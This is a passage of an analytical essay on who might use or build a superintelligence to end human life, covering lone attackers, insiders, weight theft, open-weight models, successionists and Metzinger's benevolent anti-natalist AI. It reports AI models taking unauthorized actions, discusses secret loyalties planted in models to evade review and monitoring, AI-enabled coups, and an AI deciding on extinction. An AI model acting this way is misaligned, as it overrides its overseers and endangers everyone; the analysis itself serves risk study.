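Torres describes one lone attacker who apparently did try to spare people. In 2004, after a long zoning dispute with local officials, a Colorado business owner spent more than two hours demolishing buildings in his town. He then took his own life, and nobody else died. Sympathetic residents said he had gone out of his way to avoid hurting anyone, though Torres adds that luck may have helped. If the residents were right, his concern for other people stopped him from killing them rather than leading him to look for a painless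 way to do it. Such concern probably prevents killing in most cases, but a mercy killer is dangerous because it motivates him to kill.

### People who reject the tool

Anti-technology militants would have a different reason not to use a superintelligence. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) explains that they typically see technology as a single "mega-machine" whose parts all depend on one another and which reduces people to cogs. Some want to dismantle the whole industrial system, and AI has become a new focus of their anger. A person with these beliefs is more likely to attack a data center than to ask an AI for help.

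They don't consistently avoid technology, however. GNET observes that they spread their ideas on social media, and a militant could justify to himself using a superintelligence just once, to get rid of it. But he would have to trust it to destroy itself and the system that supports it, which seems hard for someone who believes that technology is already beyond human control. Most of these militants also want people to survive and live differently, so they would have no reason to kill everyone even if they trusted a superintelligence.

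The argument is weaker for groups that have merely borrowed anti-technology ideas. GNET distinguishes movements that aim only to destroy technology from those, such as ecofascists, for whom technology is one complaint among several. An ecofascist's hostility to other people may outweigh any dislike of AI.

### Why wishes for extinction might spread

The number of people who want everyone dead may not stay as small as it seems to be now. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman describe how it might grow:

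1. AI companies build detailed simulations of the real world, at first for planning, and then sell access to the public.
2. Some customers use the simulations to commit crimes that the law would punish in reality, including murder and treason.
3. Online leaderboards appear, on which people compete to commit the most shocking simulated atrocity.
4. Joking about the destruction of humanity becomes normal, so people who mean it can pass it off as humor.
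5. Sincere wishes for extinction become more common, from motives that range from punishing humanity to ending its unhappiness.
6. Small groups rehearse a real attack inside a simulation, together with their AI systems, until they have removed every flaw, and then carry it out.

Almost all of this is hypothetical. The paper's stated purpose is to explain how AI could cause extinction to people who ask, and a plausible story is enough for that. Its one piece of historical evidence that people want extinction is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which it dates to 1991. But that movement asks people to stop having children and, as Torres notes, rejects violence and coercion. Its existence shows that a few people will argue openly for human extinction, but not that they would kill to bring it about.

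Some of the paper's steps have real counterparts. Existing rankings of mass murderers closely resemble its leaderboards, and extremists already use jokes as cover. The claim that practicing atrocities makes people want real ones is much more doubtful. Hundreds of millions of people have killed simulated victims in video games over several decades, and no noticeable demand for real omnicide has followed. The final rehearsal would also need a simulation accurate enough to reveal every problem in advance, which would be extremely hard to achieve for a plan involving all of humanity.

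Jenkins criticizes a similar weakness in thinking about terrorism. Analysts start from a vulnerability, he writes, then imagine a worst case and invent a terrorist to cause it. People come to see the scenario as possible, then probable, then inevitable and finally imminent, although nobody has learned anything new about real terrorists. When analysts instead have to plan an attack from the terrorists' point of view, he writes, they often find it less attractive than they expected. Critch and Tsimerman do give their killers motives, but they don't explain why people who had learned to enjoy shocking an audience would then want to kill it.

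There is better evidence for a less exotic route, in which powerful AI makes people feel threatened and some of them turn to extremism. *Who shapes global risk* cites a 2022 study by Stevens and Banducci, which used British election data and found that growth in extremism might go together with feeling threatened, either personally or in one's values. Torres predicted in 2016 that environmental damage and rapid technological change would produce more apocalyptic movements, which tend to arise when people face a crisis they can't solve by ordinary means. The rapid arrival of powerful AI could be such a crisis. But the British study concerned extreme political views in general, and people who feel threatened mostly want protection for themselves and their families. The danger would grow if even a small fraction of them concluded that nobody is worth protecting, but neither the study nor Torres's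 prediction can be used to estimate that fraction.

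## Who could obtain the capability, and whom a superintelligence would obey

Aum Shinrikyo failed partly through incompetence. If AI can already supply the skill such groups lack, they will become more dangerous well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### What present AI adds

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment on whether large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Each person worked alone on five tasks that together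 model the production of a virus. The staff who graded the results did not know who had used AI.

AI made no clear difference. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI users had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. From the pooled results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

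Too few people finished for the trial to settle whether AI helps novices succeed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled a novice's odds. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because manual work is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

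The models in the trial were also much weaker than those of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and set the tasks separately, so even the people who succeeded had not shown they could do the whole job unaided.

AI companies run their own tests, and Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.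 In September Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty".

Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic's verdicts sound more alarming than the trial's results, perhaps because the models were about a year newer. Anthropic was also judging its own products, and it has some commercial reason not to find that one has crossed the higher threshold.

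Both thresholds are far below what painless mass killing would require. An attack with a known chemical or biological weapon would cause pain and panic, and would leave injured survivors and mourners, so a model that helped someone carry one out would add to the risk of ordinary mass murder. The higher threshold compares a model with human experts. No human expert knows how to kill eight billion people at once without any of them noticing, so a model could replace every weapons expert in the world and still be unable to do it.

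### Who could get access

The people who built a superintelligence would be the first able to use it. This already happens with lesser models. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff were using heavily for coding and other work. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it. OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model at the time because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most advanced ones) until its filters against misuse improved. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), his reason was to make sure that safety and security kept up with development.

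These decisions keep powerful tools from strangers but not from company leaders. A chief executive who wanted to kill everyone would still have to hide the plan from the engineers who run the system, any of whom could resign or call the police. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes this as a voluntary commitment, so the company could end it. If the leader's AI could do the engineers' work, fewer people would be in a position to discover the plan.

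An employee acting alone faces more obstacles, because companies can restrict who touches the most capable models, record what they do and require a second person's approval. The worst he could do might be to tamper with a model's training so that it secretly served him while appearing to serve everyone. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar call this a secret loyalty. Colleagues who read the code might notice the tampering, but Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies, so fewer people may now read it. AI can also check code for tampering, provided nobody has tampered with the AI doing the checking. Security vetting is mostly meant to catch spies and thieves, so a conscientious employee with no criminal record who privately thinks that life should end could easily pass it.

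Governments can override companies. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to those two models on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. A week later, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that the administration would let Fable return once Anthropic had fixed a weakness in its safeguards, a fix he considered impossible. By September Anthropic was deploying a successor. Taking over a model would be harder than having it switched off, since officials would need the files, the computers and people who knew how to run them, but a determined state could obtain all three by law or by force.

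In a democracy, courts, legislators and disobedient officials could try to stop a murderous head of government from using such a system, but they might fail. The US president can already order a nuclear strike alone. *Who shapes global risk* points out that the president has four key advisers for this decision but doesn't need their consent. Governments made that arrangement because a nuclear war might leave no time for discussion, and they could use the same argument for a superintelligence. A dictator would face fewer obstacles.

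A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In November 2026 Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No theft or credible threat had prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. By the start of September, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams.

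Stolen weights are useless without enough specialized computers to run them, so another state is a likelier thief than a lone fanatic. But security has to prevent every theft, because nobody can take back a copied file. The developer also couldn't monitor how the thief used the system. If the system still refused to kill, its refusal might be the only remaining obstacle.

Ordinary customers send requests to the company's computers and never receive the model's weights. Filters can block an answer, and staff can close an account. For the most capable models, the company may first check who the customer is. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organizations it has vetted.

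Such controls fail partly because harmless and harmful work overlap. Mowshowitz argues that a model able to write secure code must also understand how to attack it, so no filter can cleanly separate the two. A filter strict enough to stop every would-be murderer would also block many engineers doing legitimate work. A plan to kill everyone at the same moment should be easier to notice than a request for help with a crime against one person, because it would require an enormous amount of work on the company's own machines. But the company would notice only if it were monitoring the system and the system had not learned to hide what it does for its user.

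Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without its developer's supervision. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that removing material on cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above the previous model's 33 percent. The removal undid about a sixth of the improvement. The model's weights became public on November 4, and by early December it led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

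The best open-weight models are some months behind the best models that companies sell, and further behind those that companies keep to themselves. If that gap held, a superintelligence that anybody could download would appear within months of the first one available to the public. But a government could forbid its release, or developers could stop publishing their best models, as Alibaba did in November 2026 when it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. Running the model would also take far more computing power than most people own. Even so, downloading a model is probably the most realistic route for a nurse or a philosophy student who wanted to end all life, and nobody could withdraw the files once they were public.

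### Access without obedience

Someone with access to a superintelligence would not necessarily control it. In 2026 Anthropic paused training in some of its test environments after its Claude models took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models. OpenAI paused some work in August, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) interpreted its chief executive's comments as a sign that Astra was misaligned, meaning that it acted against its developers' intended goals. If developers can't always get today's models to obey them, a murderer who stole a much more intelligent model should not expect it to obey reliably either.

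But suppose developers solve this problem and can make a superintelligence behave as they choose. They could build one that refuses certain orders no matter who gives them, or one that does whatever its legitimate controller says. If that controller wanted to kill everyone, this choice would matter more to the victims than any barrier to access.

The case for refusal is that it protects people from everybody, including the company and the government. The objection is that somebody has to choose what the machine will refuse, which gives a private company a veto over public decisions. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved a similar question. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) explains that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would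 accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's power to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government's argument has some force, because an army can't depend on a weapon whose manufacturer might change its behavior during a war, and voters never chose Anthropic's leaders. Yet a government that rejects every limit on its use of a superintelligence asks the public to trust every future official who might control it.

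The dispute is an imperfect guide to machines that refuse, because the refusal came from Anthropic's management, which can give in to pressure, change its mind or lose in court. A refusal trained into the model would not depend on anyone's courage at the time, although whoever controlled the next round of training could remove it.

Microsoft has put more emphasis on human control. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its own models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The code aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Under the draft, models may not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning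 (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026), and a model must fail at a task rather than work around its rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

Rules like these guard against a machine with bad goals of its own, because an operator could switch it off. They also guard against a machine that refuses for the wrong reasons, such as having misunderstood a harmless order or learned somebody's eccentric morality. They do much less against a bad operator, because the power to stop a machine doesn't protect the public if the person who holds it ordered the killing.

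A superintelligence could refuse to help kill anyone and still let people turn it off, because neither requires it to act. Such a machine would be safer than one that did whatever its controller wanted or one that fought to carry out its own moral views. But a controller who wanted to kill everyone could switch it off and train a replacement that didn't refuse. That would take time, computers and probably help, which would give other people a chance to notice.

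Refusal by machines would also work differently from refusal by people. German policemen who refused to shoot Jews seldom saved anyone, because enough of their colleagues were willing. A million copies of one model would probably either nearly all refuse or nearly all comply. If the model's refusal were sound, a killer could not get around it by looking for more willing copies, but a flaw that made one copy comply would probably make nearly all of them comply.

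### The danger from the powerful

Most of these routes favor people who are already powerful. *Who shapes global risk* describes a model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020) that explains why. The model covers biological attacks, in which an attacker has to complete a series of difficult steps without being caught. Powerful attackers are rarer than weak ones, but they are so much more likely to complete every step that they account for most of the risk. If there are ten steps, someone with a 90 percent chance at each will succeed about one time in three, while someone with a 50 percent chance at each will succeed about one time in a thousand. Sandberg and Nelson accept that this could change if technology made the steps much easier. A superintelligence that did all ten on request would remove most of the advantage of being powerful, though powerful people would still have an advantage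 in getting the superintelligence first.

The character of such people therefore matters a great deal. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that some of the worst people are unusually likely to gain power. They define malevolence by four overlapping traits: willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends, narcissism, psychopathy, and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have had several of these traits. People with these traits often crave power and may be better at getting it, because they lie easily and take large risks.

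Advanced AI could make a malevolent leader much more dangerous. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an AI that faithfully served him and a technology that kept him alive indefinitely. No assassin, rival or natural death would then end his rule. They also think such a leader would be more likely to ignore warning signs while developing AI, and that conflicts involving him would be more likely to escalate.

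Althaus and Baumann admit that some of the evidence is weak. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters and overlook it in those who didn't. Ideology and political instability could explain the atrocities at least as well as the leaders' character. But they also note that some people who rose within autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and King Juan Carlos of Spain, used their power fairly well. These cases suggest that a leader's character makes some difference, at least where few institutions restrain him.

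Their argument supports the fear of misuse much better than the fear of *painless* misuse. A sadist wants his victims to suffer, a narcissist needs living people to admire him, and a merely callous ruler would have no reason to insist on a painless method. The outcome they fear most from someone like Stalin is endless rule over people he can torment, which many would consider worse than a painless death.

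Althaus and Baumann's main remedy would also miss the mercy killer. They want tests for malevolent traits that people can't cheat, to help keep dangerous candidates out of high office and the leadership of important companies. Psychologists now rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires, which an intelligent liar can pass, and official diagnoses are mainly given to people who have already got into trouble. A better test might stop a future Stalin, but someone who wanted to end all life because he couldn't bear its suffering might answer honestly, score very high on empathy and pass.

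Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from the means of seizing power and say less about personality. In the past, anyone who wanted to overthrow a government needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. AI that can do their work removes that check. They describe three ways in which this could allow a small group to take control:

- Leaders replace people in the army or the civil service with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
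- Someone builds secret loyalties into systems that the rest of society comes to rely on.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

The head of an AI company could attempt the second and third of these, and a head of state could attempt all three. Secret loyalties would be especially hard to remove if each generation of AI passed them on while helping to train the next. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, which would mean refusing some orders from anyone, including its owner. They also recommend that developers have independent experts look for hidden loyalties and give several institutions access to the strongest systems, so that none has a monopoly.

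A small group that used AI to seize a country would be capable of mass killing and would already have removed the people who could stop it, though most people who seize a country want to rule it rather than kill everyone in it. The group's leader would depend on an AI that no human institution could check for him. If he were wrong about whether it would obey him, he would have given power to the AI.

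### Rivals and defenses

One reply is that nobody is likely to have the only superintelligence. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that remained true, a chief executive who misused his system would soon face other systems of similar ability. Amodei also expects AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others have built carelessly or used maliciously. A rival system could look for signs of a planned attack and fix the weaknesses it would exploit.

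But a few months could be a long time if AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research into better ones is meant as a first step towards limiting this speed. Companies also slow down at different times. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on. If one company slows down voluntarily, another's lead can grow, and so can the period in which nobody could match the leader's system if the wrong people gained control of it.

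The same problem exists between countries. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to reach an agreement. Having several competitors makes a monopoly less likely, but it also pressures each of them to take less care and adds to the number of parties who might misuse the system.

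Defenses would need to be in place before the attack, because killing everyone at once would leave nobody to respond. Defenders would also have to prepare for a method that no human has thought of. A rival superintelligence might anticipate the method, but nobody can check in advance whether it would.

The requirement of painlessness would help the defenders, though. An ordinary attacker needs to find only one gap, while the defenders have to close them all. An attacker determined that nobody should suffer is in the opposite position, because his plan fails if a rival's system protects a single city or raises the alarm a minute too early. If he really cared about sparing people pain, even a small chance of this ought to stop him. It would do much less to deter a killer who didn't care, since he could still murder billions of people elsewhere.

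## Replacing humanity with AI, and an AI that decides to end human life

A person who kills to end suffering wants an empty world, but someone else might accept the end of humanity so that happier or wiser beings could take our place. The wish to replace people rests on a better-known moral theory than the wish to end suffering, but gives a killer much less reason to insist on a painless method.

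### The replacement argument

According to traditional utilitarianism, people should maximize total well-being minus suffering. In *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, Jamieson (1984) described an objection to this view called the replacement argument. According to this argument, a utilitarian can't object if someone painlessly kills everyone now alive, as long as equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place.

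In a scenario Knutsson calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill every human and replace us with new beings, such as sentient machines. If humanity's future would contain 100 units of well-being and the new beings' future 101, traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right, even if Earth had become a paradise where nobody suffered. Negative utilitarianism, though less respected, gives no reason to kill anyone in such a paradise. Knutsson also finds it harder to excuse killing that creates happiness than killing that prevents harm. Most people accept that a police officer may shoot someone who is about to commit murder, but hardly anyone thinks that parents may kill a child in order to have a happier one.

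Jamieson's version specifies that the killing is painless. Suboptimal Earth doesn't, and the theory doesn't require painlessness, because enough happiness elsewhere can outweigh any amount of pain. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that every second of delay in colonizing space loses 10^14 potential lives. Suppose a painless method took one second longer to prepare than an agonizing one. The delay would lose 12,500 potential lives for each of the eight billion people spared the agony, so a utilitarian who took the estimate literally wouldn't wait. He would choose the painless method only if it were about as fast and as certain as the agonizing one.

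Some utilitarians accept the argument's conclusion. In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* (2019), Richard Ngo asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum for their views. One answered that he would rather give up his intuitions than his theory. Another argued that only experience matters and that it makes no difference who has it, which more or less implies the conclusion. A third objected that the example confuses whether the new world would be better with whether anybody should try to bring it about, given the odds of success. A handful of replies can't show how common the view is, and accepting a conclusion in a thought experiment is very different from acting on it. Honest answers may also be hard to get because, as one participant pointed out, a theory that requires people to say whatever has the best results might require them to hide what they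 think.

In another online discussion, a utilitarian described a case in which he would be happy for advanced AIs to cause human extinction, preferably without pain. In this case, humanity had decided never to leave Earth or use more energy, and the AIs needed that energy to run happy digital minds. His critic replied that European colonists could have justified exterminating Native Americans in the same way, because farming supports more people on the same land than hunting. The utilitarian answered that he strongly opposed violence and doubted that brutal conquest would ever be the best way to replace anyone. But a painless method would remove much of that doubt. Utilitarianism doesn't require the killing to be painless, but utilitarians could find replacement easier to accept if it were.

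### Why a superintelligence suits this motive

A superintelligence might fill space with new minds, which someone who wants to end suffering has reason to fear. But creating those minds is the whole purpose for someone who wants to replace humanity, and a bomb or a disease could only kill people.

Knutsson argues that a person with this motive would also attract less suspicion by working on AI than on a biological weapon, because AI has obvious benefits. An employee of an AI company could pursue his goal openly for years, since for most of that time he would be doing the same work as his colleagues.

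He would still have strong reasons to leave people alive. If the new beings could settle a billion galaxies, leaving one to humanity would mean giving up only a billionth of the total, and one of the people who answered Ngo thought it absurd to refuse even that much. A strict utilitarian would want the last billionth too, but trying to take it wouldn't be worthwhile if killing everyone added more than a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the whole project. Knutsson likewise thinks that a careful, peaceful approach to AI is plausibly the best one for a traditional utilitarian. The calculation would change if living people threatened the project, for instance by trying to switch the machines off.

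Someone who wants to replace humanity with AI also can't be sure that the successors would be happy, or that they would feel anything, because there is no agreed test for machine consciousness. If they weren't conscious, the replacement would end eight billion conscious lives and create none. Even conscious successors might be miserable. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence might build workers that feel pain, because pain steers behavior efficiently, and might have much less use for joy, which encourages play and exploration.

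### Welcoming successors without wanting anyone killed

The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö wrote in 2016 that humans should step down if wiser and more peaceful beings, with a greater appetite for life, could replace them. He expected the change to begin with genetically improved beings and continue with AIs, and pictured a night sky in which every light was "a blissful robot". Knutsson, who translated the passage, knows of no text in which Tännsjö favors killing everyone to bring this about, and thinks he may have meant a gradual and peaceful change. Tännsjö himself compares it to the old making way for the young, which doesn't require killing the old.

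People with similar hopes are now often called AI successionists. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a Vox definition, which says they believe that AIs could become our moral superiors. They therefore think it wrong to suppress AIs, or even to align them with human values, and would hand over the world to them even if humanity went extinct. According to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the entrepreneur Dan Faggella organizes symposia on what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. At one of these events, the former congressman Brad Carson argued that AI should remain a tool. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reports that Faggella called him brave for attending.

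Wanting AI to succeed humanity is different from wanting people dead. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, though they remain open to replacement. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for computer science, compared AIs to children, whom parents don't expect to be able to turn off. When an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. His reply is harder to interpret, because a person can believe the human species isn't sacred and still think it wrong to murder people.

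In an October 2026 post, Elon Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans. But the post doesn't mention killing, and comparing humans to a bootloader doesn't imply it, because a computer can keep its bootloader after the main system starts.

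Some people accept a handover because they fear mass death. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo (*Handing over humanity*, 2026) that he saw no alternative to permanent rule by a superintelligence, which he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Conversely, counting only people who call themselves successionists can miss others who want our species replaced. Torres argues that many people who reject the label still want "posthumans" to supplant our species, but want them to be transformed versions of ourselves.

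Successionists could be dangerous without wanting to kill, because someone who thinks it wrong to control a superintelligence might release one that kills everybody. If he hoped that people would be unharmed, this would be a reckless accident. If he released it to get rid of people, it would be misuse, and would fit the wish for a "fresh start" that Critch and Tsimerman list among the motives for omnicide. In either case he would have no power over how people died, because a successor free to determine the future of life could ignore his request for a painless method.

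Someone who wants AI to replace humanity may also want to end suffering. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes how stories about human cruelty and the suffering of biological life make the loss of humanity seem less dreadful. Compared with a utilitarian who only adds up happiness, someone who accepted replacement for this reason would probably care more about how people died and whether their successors suffered.

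### Metzinger's benevolent machine

The decision to end human life might not come from a person at all. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagined a superintelligence that reaches it out of kindness. The argument goes as follows:

1. A superintelligence surpasses humans at everything, including moral reasoning, and we accept it as an authority on ethics.
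2. It is benevolent and fully respects our interests and the values we gave it, so it has no hostile goal.
3. From its enormous store of data, it learns that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realize, because evolution has taught them to deceive themselves.
4. It finds that suffering is not just happiness in reverse. Suffering brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control, and humans already feel that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a happy person happier.
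5. It concludes that our own values, made consistent, put reducing suffering above increasing happiness.
6. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, so it judges that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
7. It recognizes that humans can't accept this because of their "existence bias", a drive to go on living at almost any cost. It decides to act benevolently.

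Metzinger stresses that this is a tool for thinking, not a prediction, and he gives it no probability. The argument doesn't depend on moral facts that exist independently of us, because the machine is only trying to make human intuitions consistent. Metzinger admits that the claim about suffering in step 3 might be false, or that people might make it false. In his alternative, Scenario 2, the AI helps change human brains so that life becomes worth living. But wild animals would still suffer even if the AI turned everyone into what he calls "vegan Buddhas".

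The machine's conclusion is about births. Metzinger writes that anti-natalists generally don't demand killing anyone already alive, and that their position implies humanity should "peacefully end its own existence". He imagines that the machine might then gently try to persuade us, and he expects that humans would respond by declaring war on it.

If existing people suffer more than they know, and the dead can't suffer from being dead, then steps 3 to 6 seem to support killing people painlessly as well as preventing births. The machine's respect for existing people's interests, including their wish to live, protects them. But the machine has classified that wish as a bias, and unless it respects biased wishes too, nothing in the argument clearly rules out killing.

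An end to births would not necessarily be fully painless. People who wanted children would grieve for them, and the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after it. The anti-natalist David Benatar thinks the final people's lives might be so bad that creating a few more people to ease the decline could be justified. A superintelligence could look after the last generation, but it probably couldn't replace all the company that younger people would have provided. If it forced people to stop having children, the result would not be peaceful.

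Metzinger argues that a fully rational superintelligence, lacking our existence bias, would end its own existence if it saw good reason to. The dependence of data centers on human workers would therefore not deter it from ending human life.

### Who wrote the recipe

Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, is sympathetic to the idea of existence bias and to giving priority to suffering. His main objection is that the scenario leaves out the most important decision, which is how to teach the AI ethics. He argues that there is no uniquely correct way to do this, so the AI's conclusions depend on its makers' choices.

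Even if the makers have the AI learn from examples, they must choose and label the examples. They must also decide whether the AI should infer people's values from what they actually do, or from what better-informed and more consistent versions of them would want. An AI that used actual behavior would never discover an existence bias, because it would treat people's determination to live as one of their values. An AI that used idealized wishes might discover one, but people's wishes conflict, and there are many ways to resolve the conflicts. Metzinger's ending is therefore possible only if the makers chose a method that allowed it.

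Gloor then asks whether people should rule out such an ending in advance. A complete veto could lock in a moral mistake, as past generations would have done if they had made their views permanent. Without any veto, the AI might call something moral progress when it has nothing to do with what anyone cares about. Gloor would accept a surprising conclusion more readily if the AI could persuade people by honest argument. If it couldn't, someone could fairly say that it had followed its makers' opinions rather than discovering what humans value.

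He prefers a plan that as many people as possible can support, that involves comparatively little suffering, and that has safeguards against catastrophic failure. The need for broad support almost certainly excludes ending all births, but it might allow Scenario 2. He adds that people who give priority to reducing suffering shouldn't object to traces of it in an otherwise wonderful future.

Gloor's objection makes it harder to treat the machine's decision as entirely its own. However sincerely the machine reasoned, the result would be misuse if its makers deliberately chose a recipe they expected to lead to human extinction by killing, and an accident if they didn't foresee where the recipe led. So it matters who chooses the recipe, and a few people at an AI company might do so without consulting anyone else.

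### A kind order carried out literally

A much simpler machine could reach a similar result without any moral insight. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) compare a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie", which has enormous power and follows every instruction literally, like the golem of Jewish folklore. If its final goal were to minimize human suffering, they write, it would apparently find a way to kill everyone painlessly, because there can be no human suffering without humans.

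This would be an accident, because the person who set the goal wanted people to feel better and didn't want anyone dead. It would be misuse if someone set the same goal hoping for the deaths.

Relieving everyone's suffering would also literally meet the goal, without killing anyone. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine machines with other goals, such as maximizing pleasure, that rewire human brains so that people lie on the ground in perfect contentment.

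The machine might not wait for a painless method. Suppose a painful death involves as much suffering as 100 ordinary days of life. If a painless method would take more than 100 days to develop, and the machine could do nothing to relieve people in the meantime, killing them painfully at once would cause less total suffering. A goal that covers only humans would also leave the machine indifferent to the pain of animals, or of any conscious robots it built.

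Muehlhauser and Helm were writing before chatbots, which usually understand what a person means by a request to end suffering. A crude misunderstanding is therefore less likely now. But a system could understand what people meant, and that its makers would be horrified, and still pursue a different goal that their training had given it.

### Whether painlessness changes the verdict

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad insofar as it made people suffer or killed them early against their will. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be bad in any other way. Separating the process of dying out from the state of having died out helps show where they disagree.

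*Equivalence views* hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process that causes it. *Further-loss views* add the loss of everything that would have come later, such as future happiness, art and science. *Pro-extinctionist views* hold that a world without people would be better than one with them, though most of their supporters reject killing as a way to get there. The three positions judge extinction caused by a superintelligence differently:

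| Position | It persuades everyone not to have children | It kills everyone violently | It kills everyone instantly and painlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad, if people choose freely | Terrible | Very bad if death harms the person who dies; otherwise hard to fault |
| Further-loss | Very bad | Even worse | Very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Good, or at least better than survival | A terrible process with a better result | Usually still wrong as killing, but with a better result |

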